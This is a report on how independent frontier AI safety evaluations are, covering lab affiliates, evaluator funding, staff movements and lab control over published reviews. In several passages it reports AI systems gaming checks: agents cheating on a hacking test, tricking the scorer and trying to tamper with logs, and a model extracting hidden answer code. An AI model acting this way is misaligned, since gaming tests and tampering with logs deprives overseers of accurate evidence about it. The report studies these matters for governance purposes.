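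California may still fix some of this. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a review of the law's definitions, including whether "large frontier developer" still covers the well-resourced companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that under European law, if one company builds a general-purpose model for another, the company that puts it on the EU market is the "provider" and has the legal obligations. For a consortium, the provider is usually its coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts. The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since August 2, 2026.

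Providers of the most capable models can comply with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its commitments bind "Signatories", so a parent's signature does not obviously commit a subsidiary that sells its own model. The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than an approved "safe reference model" that the company knows well enough. The reference model can be another company's if that company shares all the necessary information, including the model's parameters. This exemption could suit corporate families, because a parent can share that information with its subsidiary much more easily than an unrelated company could. The exemption is sensible when the two models are alike, but the company using it judges for itself whether they are.

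New York tracks ownership. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an affiliate and states that a joint venture can be a "person" with duties of its own. From January 2027, section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. This requirement would cover the sale of a model to a spinoff but might not cover a licence.

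A privately held developer must list every owner with a stake of at least 5%, but the threshold for a publicly traded developer is 50%. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would appear on the list today but could drop off if OpenAI went public, even though it would still appoint the board.

### OpenAI's "controlled affiliates"

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety at the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates", a phrase the California Attorney General quoted in the 2025 memorandum, which doesn't define it. OpenAI Group PBC must be a controlled affiliate, since the Foundation appoints its directors. Its wholly owned companies presumably are too, but a supplier in which OpenAI holds a few percent presumably isn't.

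The committee has a better chance of stopping a risky handover than of supervising the recipient. Its approval right covers the company's actions on safety and security, which seems to include giving a powerful model to a partner. According to the summary by Delaware News (2025), directors must consider only the mission on safety issues related to OpenAI's "technology" as well as those related to OpenAI itself. The Foundation's separate veto over sales of material assets looks less useful here. It applies to the assets of the company and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole", so licensing one model might be too small a transaction to trigger it.

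OpenAI also has two safety frameworks, which differ in which models they cover. Not For Private Gain points out that the older Preparedness Framework covers models OpenAI uses internally, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, mostly covers models it releases. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework. A subsidiary that used an unreleased model might therefore be subject mainly to the older framework, which is harder to enforce.

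Anthropic at least anticipated the problem when it wrote into its charter that the trust must hear in advance about such transfers.

### Three corporate families

| Company | Who assesses safety | Who can stop a release | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Google's internal safety councils and senior executives | Alphabet |
| Isomorphic Labs | Its own staff, presumably, with help from Google DeepMind on biological risks | Its own management and board | Alphabet and outside investors |
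| xAI | Its own staff | Its management and ultimately Musk | SpaceX, which Musk controls |
| SB OAI Japan | OpenAI, for the underlying models | OpenAI and the SSC for the models; the venture's board for its own products | OpenAI and SoftBank |

Isomorphic Labs is very likely an affiliate of Google DeepMind by any definition. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and Demis Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. According to Isomorphic's press release of May 2026, Thrive Capital led a $2.1 billion investment in the company, joined by Alphabet, its venture arm GV and several outside investors. Alphabet's remaining stake isn't publicly clear, but two months later The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* still called Isomorphic DeepMind's "sister company."

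That may not bring its models under the AI safety laws. Isomorphic Labs has built a drug design system that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier model it made with Google DeepMind, on a difficult test of how drug molecules bind to proteins. SB 53 applies only to models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A drug design system probably doesn't qualify, whatever its parent's revenue, and the EU's rules are also for general-purpose models. A specialised biology model could carry biological risks without meeting either law's definition, although being good at designing drugs isn't the same as being good at designing weapons.

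Helen King, who leads Google DeepMind's work on responsibility, promised in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model that had reached a "critical capability level" without appropriate safeguards. She said no model had reached one. She was speaking for Google DeepMind, not Isomorphic. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) sets out a joint approach to biological risks for Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Having the same owner is an advantage here, because Isomorphic's biologists can help DeepMind recognise a dangerous result and DeepMind's safety staff can help Isomorphic test for one. But if the two companies disagreed about a release, Hassabis would be in charge of both sides.

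xAI's mergers with the social network X and with SpaceX probably strengthened its legal duties. X's revenue alone is far above $500 million, so xAI is a large frontier developer regardless of how much its chatbot earns. In its August 2025 framework, one of five labs' policies compared by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it intended to make particular people responsible for particular risks. But it has no known equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, so employees who want to delay a model have to persuade managers who answer to Musk.

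It can be hard to tell which companies are a lab's affiliates. Tesla, for example, offers xAI's chatbot, Grok, in its cars, and Musk runs both companies. Whether Tesla is xAI's affiliate depends on whether he controls Tesla, which the Delaware judge also had to decide in the case over his pay.

OpenAI and SoftBank each own half of SB OAI Japan, which sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses. OpenAI can't outvote SoftBank, so the venture may not be a "controlled affiliate" that the SSC can oversee. This matters little if the models stay on servers that OpenAI controls, because OpenAI can cut off access at any time. If OpenAI handed over a copy of a model to run elsewhere, it could no longer do that, and whether the venture counts as a controlled affiliate would become important.

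### Has a model escaped its lab's rules this way?

Nobody has publicly shown that a lab moved a model to an affiliate to avoid its own safety rules, but in one known case a partner skipped a shared safety review. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board was supposed to review such uses in advance. When The New York Times asked about the tests in 2024, Microsoft first denied that they had involved OpenAI's model. It then confirmed that they had, and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

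The tests were small, and there is no sign that they hurt anyone. But OpenAI didn't control Microsoft, a minority investor that already had the model. Although the joint board had formal authority, it didn't find out about the tests in time.

### When a lab owns its evaluator

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI labs and publishes rankings of their models. The shares carried no votes, so Scale isn't Meta's affiliate under the majority test. It might be one under the power test, because Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept his seat on Scale's board.

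Scale said that it would remain independent and would not share customers' confidential information with Meta. Google and OpenAI, two large customers that compete with Meta, still pulled back from working with Scale, although OpenAI said it had already begun to do so. Scale kept publishing rankings, and there is no public evidence that it favoured Meta's models. But Scale keeps many of its test questions secret so that labs can't train their models on them, and this protection would fail if Meta, which now owns nearly half of Scale and has models in the rankings, could see the questions.

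OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find security weaknesses in products built on AI models. The software works with many developers' models, so a business using it to compare OpenAI's model with a rival's would be relying on OpenAI's software. OpenAI said the core software would stay open source. This is a better safeguard than a promise of independence, because anyone can read the code and check whether a test is unfair to a competitor, but it doesn't help with tests that OpenAI runs privately on its own models.

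**Goodfire.** Anthropic may own part of a company that assesses its competitor OpenAI. Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models, and Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic still holds the shares.

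If it does, Anthropic might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, or from learning how OpenAI's models work. A leak of that information seems the more realistic worry. Anthropic invested at most $50 million in Goodfire, which would ruin its own business if it invented problems in a client's model. But Goodfire's staff could pass on something useful by accident. The appointment is too recent to judge how well it works.

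Bak-Coleman uses the case to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 bars the company whose system is being tested from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding, however, so the gap is smaller than he suggests. He also cites a stricter model from medicine, where two American heart associations let guideline panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

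The EU Code has a similar gap. Its glossary, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires an "independent external" evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory or its "subsidiaries or associates". Under this definition, Promptfoo could not count as an independent evaluator of OpenAI's models once OpenAI owned it. But Goodfire's link to Anthropic would not by itself disqualify it as an independent evaluator of OpenAI's models, because Anthropic is not a subsidiary or associate of OpenAI.

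Labs have good reasons to own testing firms. Work like Goodfire's requires access to a model's internal activity, which labs are reluctant to give to outsiders. A testing team inside the company can start months before release and work with the engineers who fix what it finds. A lab can also pay for research that would never attract enough customers to support an independent firm. These benefits don't require anyone to treat the team's conclusions as outside evidence, and a lab that also wants outside evidence can hire a separate tester it doesn't own.

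Labs will find it harder to appoint qualified independent evaluators if they buy up too many of them. Under the EU Code, a company can go without an independent evaluator if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough.

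## Who carries out, funds and staffs safety evaluations?

Labs' own staff carry out most of the safety evaluations that labs report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, has the best count. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, about seven per card, 68% were internal, which leaves about two outside evaluations per card.

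A few groups that appear in several labs' cards do the outside evaluations, and some of them get money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the funding. Some funders would recur by chance in a field this small, so researchers compared the actual funding pattern with a random allocation and found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated. A lab that hires three evaluators to get separate opinions could therefore end up with organisations that all rely on the same foundation.

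The study covers only what labs, evaluators and funders disclose. A test that a lab ran but left out of its system card isn't among the 519 evaluations counted, and an evaluator's anonymous donors can't appear on the map of funders. The count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as an investigation that took months. Some evaluations are hard to classify because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred. For example, university researchers might write a benchmark that a lab's staff then run.

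Even when a lab discloses a test, its report may leave out facts about how the evaluators worked that readers need to interpret the results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for recording this context. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* also finds gaps in what developers report on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour. It examines 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources, and describes the developers' reporting as sparse, often superficial, and in decline on environmental impact.

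### How a lab tests its own model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how test results get from the testers to the people who decide:

1. Staff test the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI insiders, reads the report. It can ask for a "deep dive", which might include experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside assessments.
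3. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide what to do. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still halt a release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI 25% on having outsiders replicate its tests, because outsiders take part only if the company thinks they should.

The risk of self-review begins with the testers. Suppose the invented lab Pellworth treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 30% of certain laboratory tasks. After a week, the testers have got the model to complete 22%. Better prompts usually raise the score, and two more weeks might take it to 34%. If the testers stop now, they can truthfully report a score below the threshold. They know their colleagues are waiting to launch the model, and some of the testers may have helped build it.

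The advisory group then reads the report, but probably not the thousands of exchanges behind it. If its members accepted a one-week test for the last model, they will find it awkward to object to one now. The chief executive gets a summary that includes the 22% figure. Everyone involved may also own shares that would lose value if the launch were delayed.

At Pellworth, everyone who decides when the testers have done enough has a stake in the launch, so safety testing can go wrong even if nobody there lies.

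### What an internal audit would add

Listed companies and banks usually have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's controls work. It reports directly to the board, so the managers it criticises can't easily suppress its findings. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking labs' governance as a whole or checking whether labs followed their own safety frameworks.

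Auditors could check whether a model's tests measure the right thing, whether systems such as logging and access controls work, and whether the right people made decisions with the right information. At Pellworth, an auditor might find the message in which a manager refused a tester's request for two more weeks, and could take it directly to the board.

Checking the systems might be even more useful, because auditors routinely look for safeguards that are documented but not switched on. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

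An audit can still miss the danger, especially if it looks mainly at paperwork. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies but failed to patch a known vulnerability, which hackers exploited in 2017. Audits also go out of date. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but by one estimate the researchers cite, major AI models came out about every 110 days, so a lab could release three more models before its next audit. For sudden problems, the researchers suggest narrower reviews that take six to eight weeks.

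Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a lab would probably move some of its safety staff into the audit team. They might then check controls they had designed, so they would need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm would look more independent, but the lab would have to share more secrets with it, and the firm might also want to sell the lab consulting, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the lab's staff who can bring in outside specialists.

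Internal auditors can't stop a release, and they depend on the board to act on their findings. If the directors have a conflict of interest, a good audit informs them better but doesn't remove the conflict. At OpenAI, the auditors' reports would be more useful if they also went directly to the Safety and Security Committee, because two of its members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not directors of the company.

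### Who the outside evaluators are

Outside evaluation depends on a few organisations. Brundage and colleagues name four specialised private groups (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Labs have also begun to use other kinds of firm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. It requires evaluators to have expertise and to be independent of the company, which includes owning no equity in it and not depending on it financially.

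The evaluators disagree about whether to take money from labs. The table draws on METR's account of its funding, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Income | Policy on lab money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Takes none from AI companies or from employees of the leading labs, but uses models free of charge |
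| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Fees, investment and some philanthropy | Generally asks labs to pay a market price, but refuses payment that depends on the result |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Includes donations from lab employees | May accept it, with limits and public disclosure |
| AISI and CAISI | Government bodies | Mainly public budgets | Don't depend on fees from the labs they test |

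**METR.** *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, by METR's founder, described METR as open to donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations from lab employees. According to Impala's charity database entry, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2025 against a budget of $8.2 million, and no single source provided half of that revenue. METR could therefore probably survive losing an offended donor. Losing the access and free use of models that labs provide would be harder to manage.

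Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. Apart from payment for evaluations, it refuses grants and investments from labs it evaluates, and it bars staff with a financial interest in a lab from working on that lab's evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses. But Apollo still has a reason to want repeat business, and that incentive can tempt an evaluator to issue a false pass. Kalkar and colleagues warn that letting companies choose and pay their own reviewers has failed before.

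Apollo's change of legal form added another potential conflict of interest. Apollo Research (2026) says it has raised money from investors and is building a separate business selling tools to monitor AI agents, starting with companies at the forefront of building or using them. Some of the labs it evaluates could therefore become its customers. The US Congress banned auditors from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit because of conflicts like this. As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved some board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

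Still, there is a reasonable case for charging fees. Apollo says it would struggle to meet demand as a nonprofit, and philanthropy also creates dependence. Apollo once received about $2.2 million from a single foundation, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. Adan and colleagues, who studied evaluation groups in Africa, found that a grant for a single project can pay for one good evaluation but won't keep a team together to test the model again after an update.

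The government institutes AISI and CAISI don't need labs' fees, but they lack some of the necessary skills. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, reports that the institutes have to subcontract or rely on outside experts to fulfil their basic mandates. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made five grants to strengthen government testing and protect it from being dismantled. AISI also helps fund METR, so a report from a government institute and one from METR may be less separate than they look.

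### Donors who own shares in labs

Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It took no money from the labs themselves and, when it last updated its policy in November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation.

An evaluator can have an indirect stake in a lab if its donors own the lab's shares. Suppose the Anthropic employees who provide 32% of Transluce's revenue hold most of their wealth in Anthropic stock and give away a fixed fraction of that wealth every year. If a damaging report cut the share price by 5%, their donations would also fall by 5%, and Transluce would lose 1.6% of its revenue. If Anthropic lost half its value, Transluce would lose 16%. For any evaluator, the percentage loss in revenue is the share of its income that comes from such donors multiplied by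 the percentage fall in the share price.

Future donations are a bigger temptation to soften a report than a loss of 1.6%, which wouldn't tempt many people. Seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which comes to roughly $118 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. METR's entire revenue in 2025 was about 0.01% of that $118 billion. Any evaluator that hopes for a small part of this money has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders, even if no founder ever mentions a report.

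Transluce sensibly refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits, discloses relevant donations when it publishes findings, and treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI. But it counts donors as lab employees only if they worked at a lab when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic a month before donating and kept all her shares would not be included in the 32%, so the share of revenue tied to the labs' value could be higher. Outsiders can notice this only because Transluce publishes its figures and definitions, which is more than most evaluators do.

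METR's ban on employees' donations goes further, but METR also receives money from pooled funds, and its list of supporters doesn't identify who paid into them. Some research groups own AI shares directly. Epoch AI's *Support us* says the group holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI also tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, so its savings may grow with the industry it measures. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers.

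### The same people in different jobs

Christiano has worked for or overseen almost every kind of organisation involved in evaluating AI. The table combines accounts from the OpenAI Foundation, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) and Anthropic.

| When | Role |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Led alignment research at OpenAI |
| After leaving OpenAI | Founded the Alignment Research Center and launched the evaluation project that is now part of METR |
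| 2023 to April 2024 | One of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| From April 2024 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and conduct tests of leading models |
| From September 2026 | Member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC, while still advising CAISI, the institute's successor |

He has generally given up one role before it could conflict with the next. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that he left Anthropic's trust to join the government, so he didn't oversee a lab while testing its models. Jason Matheny, another of the first trustees, had stepped down four months earlier because the role might conflict with policy work at RAND, the research organisation he ran.

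Christiano kept his advisory job at CAISI when he joined OpenAI's board. He is recused from all model evaluations there, so the government can no longer use one of the best-known experts on evaluations for that work.

Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports a general criticism of such moves, that AI companies are hiring senior officials to influence regulation. An official who hopes for a position at a lab may also be reluctant to annoy it while still in government. Nothing suggests that Christiano went easy on OpenAI, and someone trying to please an AI company would be unlikely to publish estimates of the danger like his.

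Family ties can also create conflicts of interest. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. This partly addresses the concern, but his appointment was announced about two weeks after the investigation report, and board appointments often take longer to arrange. It would help to know when the discussions began and whether the investigator knew about them.

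People also move between funders, labs and evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, led the technical AI safety programme at the large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving before joining METR, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. METR's published list of supporters doesn't name Coefficient Giving, so her former employer doesn't obviously fund her work evaluating labs. Curi adds that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR.

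A tester who comes from a lab may trust her old colleagues too readily or still own shares in the lab. Selling the shares would fix only the second problem. The labs' salaries also make a future job there tempting, and Barnes has said that pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit.

### Does the field only look independent?

The most direct criticism of these ties came in November 2026, in Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Twelve organisations that call themselves independent had formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Bak-Coleman (2026) traced where such groups get their money and staff. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that help to create evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

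One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs a Forum member called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked at Longview Philanthropy, a funder connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations). Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was once a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman says that independence depends on how a reasonable outsider would see someone, and that nobody can simply declare it. He asks readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity between them and the people who check their pollution. METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar test, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details of a conflict.

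Bak-Coleman expects people to answer that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Moving the shares stops the donors from profiting personally, but the charity can give away more money when the shares rise, so its grants may still depend on the labs' success. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a much larger scale.

The comparison with oil companies works less well for motives, because many of these funders and researchers came to AI safety thinking that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They may be too gentle with labs because of financial ties and friendships, but that belief may also make them too quick to find danger. Labs have complained about the same connections, and Curi reports that some AI executives and White House officials think existing evaluators are too close to top AI companies. A map of who knows whom can't show which bias is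 stronger, or whether they roughly cancel out in a particular report.

AI companies and safety officials had answered part of this criticism before Bak-Coleman wrote. According to Curi, they say that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of leading labs are well suited to evaluating what models can do. This is probably true. Excluding everyone with a past connection to a lab would reduce an evaluator's conflicts of interest, but the evaluator would also know much less about what to look for. But this argument supports hiring former lab staff, and has little bearing on who should fund evaluations. METR already hires former lab staff while refusing money from the labs they worked for.

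Another reply is that donors don't control what evaluators publish. Transluce's policy supports this, and METR takes no money from the labs. Such rules protect a report from a donor who wants to rewrite it, but they can do little to stop an evaluator from considering next year's donations when choosing projects, because that influence would leave no altered draft to compare with an original.

Evaluators can also point to reports that are unflattering to labs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood found in the Hugging Face case, which reflects poorly on OpenAI's controls. Within four hours, OpenAI's agents had developed a way to cheat on an entire hacking test. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

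The report is good evidence that METR and Redwood will publish embarrassing details. It is weaker evidence about how evaluators behave when only they and the lab know about a problem, such as a worrying test result in a model the lab hasn't announced. This incident was famous, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility before METR and Redwood investigated, so playing it down would have damaged their reputations.

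### Does funding change the results?

No published study seems to have shown that an evaluator's funding affects its findings about AI models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps who pays whom, but neither it nor Bak-Coleman's network compares the results of evaluators with different funders.

A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found that drug studies with industry sponsors report favourable conclusions more often than other studies do. Bak-Coleman links to this review. Medical researchers can compare many trials of similar drugs, but AI evaluators rarely run the same test on the same model, so a difference between two reports may come from the method rather than the funding.

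Labs also often fix problems before they release a model. If METR finds a serious fault in March and the lab repairs it by April, the system card may show a good result even though METR's first assessment was harsh. A researcher who had only the published cards would mistake METR for a lenient evaluator. To avoid that mistake, she would need the evaluators' first drafts and the results they gave the lab before release, which labs and evaluators seldom publish.

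## How much control do labs keep over outside evaluations?

A lab can influence an outside evaluation at almost every stage, from choosing the evaluator to reading the draft report. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators better access and more freedom to state their conclusions. But both labs still choose their evaluators, decide most of what the evaluators can look at, and can keep evidence out of the published report.

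### From invitation to publication

Suppose Pellworth, the invented lab, invites Tarn to test a new model. The table lists Pellworth's decisions in order and one way each could make the model look safer than it is.

| What Pellworth decides | How it could flatter the model |
|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Pellworth picks a firm known for mild reports |
| Scope | Tarn may test for biological risks but not for hacking |
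| Time | Tarn gets one week instead of six |
| Model version | Tarn tests an early version that is less capable than the final one |
| Data | Pellworth keeps back records of the model's past misbehaviour |
| Pay | Tarn earns enough from Pellworth to fear losing the work |
| Confidentiality | Tarn may not repeat what Pellworth's staff tell it |
| Review of the text | Pellworth removes the most worrying evidence |
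| Future invitations | Tarn softens its report in the hope of coming back |

These decisions affect the report in much the same way even if Pellworth has a legitimate reason for them. It may give Tarn only a week because the final version of the model was late, or withhold records because they contain customers' data.

The effect of limited time is the easiest to calculate. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of its runs, the chance that Tarn sees misbehavior at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Suppose Pellworth's model sabotages one task in 1,000. If Tarn has time for 500 runs, it has a 39% chance of seeing any sabotage. With 3,000 runs, the chance is 95%. An honest evaluator on a short visit will therefore often report that it found nothing, even though the model sometimes sabotages tasks.

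Labs also decide whether to invite outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI says it lets outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability, such as hacking or deception. An evaluator can therefore have little say over what it tests, even when it chooses its own methods.

METR and Redwood Research published embarrassing findings about the attack on Hugging Face despite having limited access and only six days on site. But they had to rely on OpenAI for much of what they knew about its infrastructure, and they had little time to look for problems that nobody had mentioned.

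### The GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Lawyers might reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a safety evaluation should need approval from a communications team, whose usual job is to protect the company's reputation.

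METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI was reviewing its work for confidential information, not approving its conclusions about risk, and that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone because of the review. It could also publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

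That legal right mattered because METR's measurements were inconclusive. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

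| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been private and had shown an alarming jump, METR would have reached a different conclusion, and OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it.

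OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also told METR about cases in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR counted this openness in OpenAI's favour, and the confidentiality terms don't mean that OpenAI was hiding something. METR defended those terms, since a lab will share more technical detail with outsiders who can't pass it on. The trade-off is real, but under these terms the public benefits only as long as the lab chooses to be reasonable.

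### The fight over publication

The labs promised better terms in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

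In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The labs worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company might carry its ideas to a rival. One of the two people said the talks also covered having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

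Labs have good reason to worry about leaks. A small improvement in training can be worth a lot of money, and an evaluator who has seen how one lab achieved it will still know when she visits the next. Anthropic also cites the security risk that malicious actors could use some of the information relevant to its safety work.

Both proposed precautions would have drawbacks, though. Employees are less likely to be frank with an evaluator if a colleague is watching. Exclusivity would make an evaluator more dependent on its host, because it would have no other lab to work with if the host were displeased. Exclusivity would also make it harder for one person to compare labs. Applying the ban to individuals would do less harm than applying it to whole organisations. METR, at least, has since agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

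The information labs want to keep secret is also often evidence about safety. How fast a lab's models are improving, for example, is useful to competitors and essential to anyone trying to judge the risk. Another person with experience of the labs told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR reviewed Anthropic's work three times in the autumn of 2026, and the terms of review changed. Two of the reviews covered parts of the company's regular risk report, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low.

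The terms of the earliest review gave Anthropic the most power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little additional confidential information to reveal.

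Sixteen days later METR published two documents under newer terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. The larger document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

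METR therefore had more of its evidence removed under the better contract. The team had seen much more, so there was more to remove. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied data on staffing, computing and the performance of unreleased models. Even so, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR only in October, when most of the 11 weeks had passed, so this work isn't a fair test of what that access will involve.

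The redactions matter because the result was uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. With evidence redacted, readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement about which figure to believe, so it matters more than usual whether METR is independent.

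Anthropic did not use its powers to suppress disagreement. In the second November document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was published two weeks before Anthropic's public share offering, which made the disagreement awkward for the company.

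### Paying Accenture

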